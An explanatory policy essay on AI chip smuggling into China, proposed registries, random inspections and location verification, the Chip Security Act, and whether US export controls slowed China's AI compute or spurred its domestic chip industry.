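At first the illegal trade looked small. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for IAPS, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of controlled chips to reach China that year, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. Traders in Shenzhen were selling small quantities, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone who seemed to have obtained four H100s. By comparison, a frontier developer had tens of thousands of such chips.

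Grunewald and Aird expected the incentive to smuggle to grow as new chips moved further beyond the fixed export limits.

They thought smugglers would work through third countries, most likely India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam. Buying chips is easier where local demand makes a large order look normal, courts are weak, and the government favours China or stays neutral. To send the chips on, smugglers would want a busy port or cargo airport in a country that already ships a lot of electronics to China.

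Grunewald and Aird worked out two schemes in detail. In one, smugglers set up shell companies in several countries and place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. This might bring 1,500 chips into China in 2025. In the other, they open a cloud company that serves some real customers, order chips in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and send a large share to China. The seller would vet such a buyer more strictly, but the scheme might move 14,000 chips. Smuggling costs per chip would also be lower, reducing the computing power that a dollar buys by about 3%, compared with 20% for the shell companies. All these figures are very uncertain, and the range for the cloud scheme runs from 900 to 210,000 chips.

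Their overall estimate was lower, at 5,500 chips in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle on a large scale and the United States took no new measures. They lowered it partly because of a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks. They still saw about a 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the estimate for training GPT-4.

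### A registry with random inspections

Of Grunewald and Aird's six recommendations, they were confident of only two: a registry of exported chips and more money for BIS. Tim Fist and Grunewald turned the registry into a procedure in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023):

1. Exporters report who owns each controlled chip, and owners report when they resell, destroy or lose one. BIS collects the reports as a condition of export licences that it would normally approve.
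2. Every two weeks, BIS picks chips from the registry at random and tells their owners to produce them at short notice.
3. The owners post the chips to the nearest of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world.
4. Staff confirm each chip's identity, look for signs of tampering and check from the postal receipts where the package came from.
5. BIS returns the chip within a day or two. If it never arrived or failed the check, BIS can investigate its present and past owners, visit their premises or temporarily bar them from buying more.

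The deadline must be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China. Fist and Grunewald did not expect the scheme to disrupt data centres much. They estimated that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year, so operators already replace roughly a hundred times as many chips as inspectors would request.

### What 5,000 inspections would show

Inspectors do not need to find every smuggled chip to learn that someone is smuggling on a large scale. Let S be the number of exported chips in the registry and N the number that smugglers have taken. One random inspection misses the smuggled chips with probability 1 − N ÷ S, and n inspections all miss them with probability (1 − N ÷ S)ⁿ. To find at least one with probability p, inspectors therefore need:

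n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N ÷ S)

This is a simpler relative of Shavit's formula for finding traces of a forbidden training run. Fist and Grunewald set N at 10,000, about enough for a large AI cluster at the time, and p at 90%. They estimated that 1 million controlled chips were then outside the United States, which gives 229 inspections. They wanted that confidence for every six-month period, so the annual figure was about 460. For a stock of 10 million chips:

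ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 2,300 inspections per half-year, or 4,600 a year

By this estimate, 5,000 inspections a year would give over 90% confidence that no one was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. If smugglers had taken 10,000 chips, inspectors making 2,500 inspections each half-year would have a 92% chance of noticing at least one missing chip.

The result assumes that every exported chip is in the registry, that nobody can predict which chips BIS will pick, and that a smuggled chip always fails its inspection. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an owner might send a convincing copy or persuade BIS that the chip had burned out. If smugglers got away with this half the time, the same 2,500 inspections would have a smaller chance of exposing them:

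1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 71%

BIS would then need about 9,200 inspections a year to get back to 90%.

Some honest owners would also fail inspections because they missed the deadline or lost track of a chip. If 1% of inspections of honest owners failed, BIS would get 25 false alarms in six months and only two or three real ones. Inspectors could still find a 10,000-chip operation, but only by following up every failure.

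More inspections would add little to the programme's cost, because most of the money would pay for staff. Fist and Grunewald estimated that each inspection would cost $200 and the whole programme about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections, or $11.8 million for 5,000. The total was about 5% of BIS's budget.

### From hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist published a new estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, also for CNAS. Their median estimate was that 140,000 chips had been smuggled to China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2026 Tavenner's CSET interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* cited an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.

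| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2023 | Hundreds | 25 to 5,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird, if smugglers tried on a large scale | 2025 | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Cited by CSET | 2024 and 2025 | Over 450,000 | Not given |

The 2023 forecasts simulated smuggling schemes that hardly anyone had yet tried, and Fist and Grunewald warned that the forecasts relied on many subjective judgements. Later estimates start from the more than ten schemes exposed by US indictments and investigative journalists, which together give a minimum size for the trade. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI then built statistical models to estimate how much smuggling remained undetected.

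Most of the uncertainty comes from that last step. Suppose the known schemes accounted for 50,000 chips. If they were half of all smuggling, the total would be 100,000, but if they were a tenth, it would be 500,000. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET used the same two proportions to explain to Tavenner's readers why nobody knows the true volume.

Even so, an average of 225,000 chips a year is nine times the 25,000 that Grunewald and Aird had treated as an unlikely bad outcome, and just above the top of their range for 2025. CSET compared the two-year total to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026, but the chips went to more than one buyer, so they would not have worked as one machine.

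Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He denied that Nvidia had broken the export rules and said the chips had leaked from "our customers' customers' customer".

Senators questioned him about Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to *AI and spies* (2026), the New York Times had reported in October that US officials also suspected an executive linked to the company of passing information to Beijing. Huang later acknowledged an affair with the executive but said he did not believe she was a spy. China called the allegations baseless.

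If the suspicion is right, Megaspeed would be a large example of the cloud scheme that Grunewald and Aird described in 2023. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Nvidia had found no proof and that the Justice Department was still investigating. Huang said Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed until "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer then stopped sales to the company, which was Nvidia's only sanction. By then Megaspeed had bought chips worth billions of dollars.

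### Timing a signal

Location verification means checking by technical methods where a chip physically is. The leading version relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

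maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.008 s ÷ 2 = 1,200 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can also delay a signal.

The method works less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from it, so a chip would have to answer a landmark in Hanoi within about one millisecond to show that it is not in China. Ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time.

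A smuggler cannot make a chip in China appear closer to the landmark by relaying its responses, since a relay only adds delay. The smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key to a device near the landmark, or take control of the software that sends the responses. Either would take skill, but Baker and colleagues doubted that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

It would be easier to leave the chip disconnected and say it was broken or in storage. A regulator would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding, and legitimately held chips can be offline for a long time. Huang told the senators that customers often keep new machines in their boxes for weeks or months. A landmark cannot locate a chip that doesn't respond, but an inspector can open the box and check.

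A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip, which its owner may be renting to a Chinese company.

In September 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most thorough assessment of these methods, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They looked for a method that was accurate, secure and repeatable, and that regulators could verify. Only timed signals and on-site inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections, chip-inventory software and the cheap mail-in inspections that Fist and Grunewald had favoured were not secure enough.

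On-site visits would strain BIS much more than parcels would. In 2021 the agency made about 1,000 end-use checks across every kind of controlled export. In these checks, officials verify a buyer or visit to see whether goods are where they should be. A single visit to a large data centre might cover several of the 5,000 randomly chosen chips, but inspecting them all would still take many more trips than BIS was used to making.

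Feldgoise and his colleagues also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. On-site inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The team described the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial" and expected it to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading it. The added expense for smugglers matters if Grunewald and Aird were right that a front company loses only about 3% to smuggling costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is impossible to know how many smugglers the extra expense would deter.

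CSET therefore gave location verification only lukewarm support. Its report recommends timed signals, with inspections to follow up leads, if policymakers decide to verify locations at all, but warns that the shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. It calls for a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and for a single body to keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body would need much the same list of chips and owners as the registry proposed in 2023.

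### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The requirement would cover exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, which is essential because factories in Asia make most of these chips. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including timed signals and on-site audits.

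The bill gained support after the Megaspeed reports. On December 3, 2026, shortly before the hearing with Huang, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. But as of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text, and its requirements may differ from the March version.

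The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that when he discussed the technical details privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

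The two statements are compatible if Nvidia meant that it could build the system and the association meant that nobody knew how well it would work. CSET's findings partly support both. No government has used the method on millions of chips, so "untested" is a fair description, but that is also a reason to start with a trial.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. That would give officials some information before any law takes effect. But Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be monitoring, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET's proposal for an independent operator is meant to avoid.

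Other critics think the bill is too weak. In the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who supports tracking but has no legal training, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The calculation behind the 5,000 inspections then fails, because it assumes that a missing chip is as likely to be picked as any other.

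Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which were shorter in the first version of the bill. If smuggling continued at the average rate of 2024 and 2025, another 225,000 chips would reach China in the year the Commerce Department has to act. The bill's approach also would not bring back chips that are already there.

The choice of mechanism will matter more than the deadline. If the Commerce Department wanted to please chipmakers, it could accept companies' own statements about where their chips are, which is one of the options Newsroom America lists. CSET also favours letting companies choose at first, but only among methods that pass all four of its tests.

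### BIS's budget and the missing registry

According to Fist and Grunewald, BIS's core budget had grown by only about 2.5% after inflation since 2020, while its duties had expanded considerably. They asked Congress for an extra $57 million a year, including $10 million to $12 million for the registry and inspections. Most of the rest would go to better data systems and enforcement. At $30,000 each, 450,000 smuggled chips would be worth $13.5 billion.

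The lack of a registry probably did more harm than the lack of inspectors. Suppose that BIS had kept one, that it listed 10 million chips at the end of 2025, and that 450,000 of them were in China. Inspectors would then have needed very few checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip:

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 450,000 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 50 inspections

If half the smuggled chips had passed inspection, about 100 checks would have been enough. BIS was already making ten times as many end-use checks in 2021. It had no list of chips to sample at random, so it relied on tips, intelligence, trade records and companies' own disclosures. These sources are more likely to expose careless smugglers than careful ones.

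Money was not the only obstacle to a registry. Fist and Grunewald thought that BIS could run a pilot for less than $1 million by redirecting some of its existing checks, and could collect the data through export licences. Officials may also have failed to act on what they knew. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia to find out what the company was told about the risk of diversion. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17.

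In 2023, Grunewald and Aird suggested studying a licence requirement for chips going to the most likely transit countries. The BIS rule of November 2026 imposed one for chips going to five countries, four of which were on the list in their study. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

The smuggling of 2024 and 2025 is therefore good evidence that export controls fail when the enforcing agency cannot see where goods go. We can learn little from it about whether tracking works, because BIS never tried tracking on a large scale. The case for tracking still rests on calculations and simulations. A year of random inspections in one country, such as Malaysia, would test it much better.

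Even a good registry would mostly reveal smuggling after the chips had gone. The last registered owner might be a shell company with no staff, which would lose nothing from a ban on further purchases. Tracking would work better against a front company that runs a real cloud business, because it has premises to search, customers to lose and a reason to keep Nvidia's trust. Grunewald and Aird expected such front companies to be the larger threat, able to move about nine times as many chips as the shell companies.

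## Have chip controls slowed China or spurred its own industry?

Critics of the 2022 chip restrictions predicted that they would backfire, because Chinese designers would take Nvidia's customers and use the revenue to catch up. They expected Chinese AI companies to suffer for a few years, but thought China would end up with a chip industry that no longer depended on the United States. CSIS noted that investors also feared a Chinese substitute for Nvidia's CUDA software might win customers in other countries.

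Gregory Allen of CSIS made the opposite prediction. He expected the controls on machines and foreign factories to leave Chinese designers with customers and money but nobody to make advanced chips in quantity. He saw one way around this, designing chips with pirated software and making them in China on older machines, but called it complicated, expensive and risky. He also warned that before the ban, Chinese companies had been buying far more machines than they needed.

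The controls could both slow China and spur its chip industry for a while. Chinese designers might sell every chip they could get made, at good prices, and still supply only a small part of the computing power that Nvidia would have sold without the controls.

### The Mate 60 Pro

The first test of the controls came on August 29, 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a processor designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon and made by SMIC. The processor was a 7-nanometre chip, while the October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese factories back to technology less advanced than 14 nanometres. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China at the time.

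Chinese state media declared that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". In Washington, the phone raised doubts about whether the controls still worked. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the chip was a real breakthrough and showed that the controls had not fully achieved their aims, but not that they were useless.

The phone was a poor test of the 2022 rules, because SMIC had done much of the work before they existed. It was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and had been developing the improved process used for the phone since early 2020. It had also bought most of the machines legally. Earlier US restrictions covered only equipment "uniquely required" for the most advanced chips, but more than 90% of the machines in a 7-nanometre factory can sometimes also make older chips. Between November 2020 and April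 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.

SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used the previous kind of lithography, as TSMC had for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. This method prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. An AI processor is also several times the size of a phone processor, so each defect wastes more silicon. The phone showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, but it was much weaker evidence that SMIC could make AI chips cheaply and in large numbers, or add production lines after Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre factory needs.

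### Chinese AI chips in 2026

The critics were right about sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that by June 2026 the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

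Output has grown too. Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI* put Huawei's expected production of Ascend chips, its AI processors, at 400,000 in 2025, with plans for more than a million in 2026. But Chinese factories did not make all of the silicon. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Ascend 910C joins two processor dies in one package, so 2 million dies could make a million 910Cs, or two and a half years of production at the 2025 rate. To the extent that Huawei's growth relied on TSMC dies, it is evidence of weak enforcement rather than of strong Chinese factories.

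The November 2026 rule that restricted cloud access also made this route harder. Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced processors were AI chips that needed a licence. Morrison Foerster explained that BIS has now narrowed how a factory can rebut that presumption when it works for a designer that the US government has not approved.

Estimates of China's capacity to make AI chips on its own seem to conflict. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres or better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

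The difference is largely due to memory. A processor die needs high-bandwidth memory to work as an AI chip, and the United States banned exports of that memory to China in December 2024. Epoch AI's 4% includes chips with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and some with slower substitutes. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume in late November 2026, though Huawei was shipping its own from a supplier it did not name.

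The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* described the 910C, one of Huawei's best chips, as close to Nvidia's H100 in computing speed but with less memory bandwidth. It found that Chinese chips had begun to compete in inference but not in training, and that many Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips.

Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascends and has about twice the performance of Nvidia's GB200 system, which has 72 chips. Each Ascend therefore contributes:

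2 × 72 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.38 times as much as one of Nvidia's chips

This works for a buyer with enough electricity and enough chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the key measure is total computing power, the quality of the chips multiplied by their number. On that measure, Huawei is falling further behind even as it grows. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures leave out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, so they understate China's total.

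The shortage also shows in individual data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the largest has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, Horinger has the capacity of about 105,000. At 40% utilisation, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about four and a half months there.

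Allen's prediction has therefore held so far, though memory has been a tighter limit than the processors that dominated the debate in 2022. It may not hold much longer, because Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030. In September 2026, Huawei announced that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive nine months early, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

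### Three months behind

Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October Epoch AI had put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers models that American companies have not released.

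It is tempting to conclude that the controls failed. But compute has a smaller effect on the gap in months than one might expect, as Ho and colleagues' central estimates show. On their scale, the capability of leading models rises by about 0.55 units a year. A developer with equally good methods but only a tenth of the training compute would be behind by:

0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress

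With half the compute, the developer would be only two and a half months behind. If the controls had halved the compute behind China's best model, one might therefore see a gap of three months. A gap of six and a half months would correspond to about a sixth of the compute. These conversions are rough because the estimate of how much compute matters is very uncertain. Followers can also save compute by distilling the leaders' models or using published methods.

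A strong Chinese model does not prove that China can manage without American chips. According to CSIS, DeepSeek used chips bought before the ban, other imports and smuggled hardware. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad. A model trained on such chips may show that the controls leaked, but it does not show that they spurred China's own chip industry, which is the failure critics predicted.

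Chinese developers have complained about a lack of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. Companies that want import licences have a reason to stress the shortage, but that hardly explains why DeepSeek would point out a weakness in its own product.

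Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged Chinese developers to devise many of the techniques they have since published. If so, the controls improved Chinese methods, though American companies can use the same techniques on far more chips.

Judging the controls requires comparing China's computing power with what it would have had without them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the actual amount at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world total. This includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

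Nobody can observe what China would have bought without the controls, but there are some clues. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese customers had bought even 10% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, they would have received at least 2.5 times what Huawei produced that year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s, an improved version of the H100 with more memory, would exceed everything China could make until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so such a sale would also roughly double China's total computing power as estimated by ChinaTalk.

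By this comparison, China has lost far more computing power to the controls than its own industry has gained. The critics' prediction was about the long run, however, and would come true if Chinese designers used their protected market to catch up and then kept their customers after Nvidia returned. Export controls also impose significant costs on the firms whose technology they are meant to protect, according to a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York cited in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*. Those firms may then have less to spend on research, which would narrow the American lead.

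### Two years of changing US policy

Repeated changes to the controls also make their effect harder to measure. Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and then the weaker H20.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It let close allies buy freely, limited how many chips most other countries could import, and kept China shut out. The rule would have made it harder to send chips to China through third countries. Companies had 120 days to prepare, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but on May 13, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

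On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning was directly relevant to the fear that Chinese chips would win customers abroad, because it gave foreign buyers a legal reason to avoid them.

BIS took another 18 months to formally repeal most of the diffusion rule, in November 2026. Meanwhile, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, as they had since 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026).

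Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After meeting Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the much faster H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with a case-by-case review. Nvidia had to bring the chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

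Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had lobbied for these sales. He said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His opponents wanted to deny Chinese developers the computing power. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve licences faster. Yet he told Congress on July 14 that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

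By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, each reportedly for up to 100,000 chips. A full million H200s would have added more than a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. But Chinese authorities didn't let in the first deliveries until August, approved them case by case, and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

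AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough for about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

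Huang resigned over his ties to the former head of Megaspeed. Days later, on November 17, his interim successor, Colette Kress, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume. Tang reported that the administration had issued its restrictions on cloud access the day before, as Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

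Researchers therefore have no long period of steady controls to study. From 2022 to 2026, Chinese developers could use older American chips, legal but weaker ones, smuggled and rented ones, and finally a few licensed H200s. Buyers also had reason to stockpile whenever they expected a new ban. H200s that arrived in 2026 may partly explain any improvement in Chinese models in 2027, and Beijing's import limits will be part of the reason if those models fall behind.

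### China's own account

Chinese officials have said from the start that the controls would backfire. In October 2022 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and said they would hurt American companies without stopping China's development. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December. In March 2025 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that blockades and suppression lead to breakthroughs and innovation.

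In more practical settings, Chinese leaders have been franker about the country's weaknesses. Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China must recognise its gaps in AI and master high-end chips and basic software. That June, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the party newspaper People's Daily that Americans exaggerated his company's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. He said Huawei made up for this by using mathematics and linking many chips together.

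Some Chinese experts see American chips as a danger. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's chip industry association, urged Asian countries in September 2025 to stop relying on Nvidia's processors for AI. Two months earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American experts who said that such chips could track users or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such feature. The episode is a problem for supporters of location verification, because a tracking requirement gives Beijing another argument for buying Chinese chips.

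China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is older than the 2022 controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial policy in 2015. After the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, self-sufficiency also became a matter of national security, according to CSIS's study of the Mate 60 Pro. By 2021, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain. The 2022 controls gave this effort more urgency and far more customers. Beijing also used the controls to justify large investments in young chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

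Chinese officials now seem willing to accept slower AI development to protect those companies. They held back H200s that Chinese developers wanted and the United States was ready to sell. This also weakens Huang's argument for selling to China, because sales can keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia only if Beijing lets them buy.
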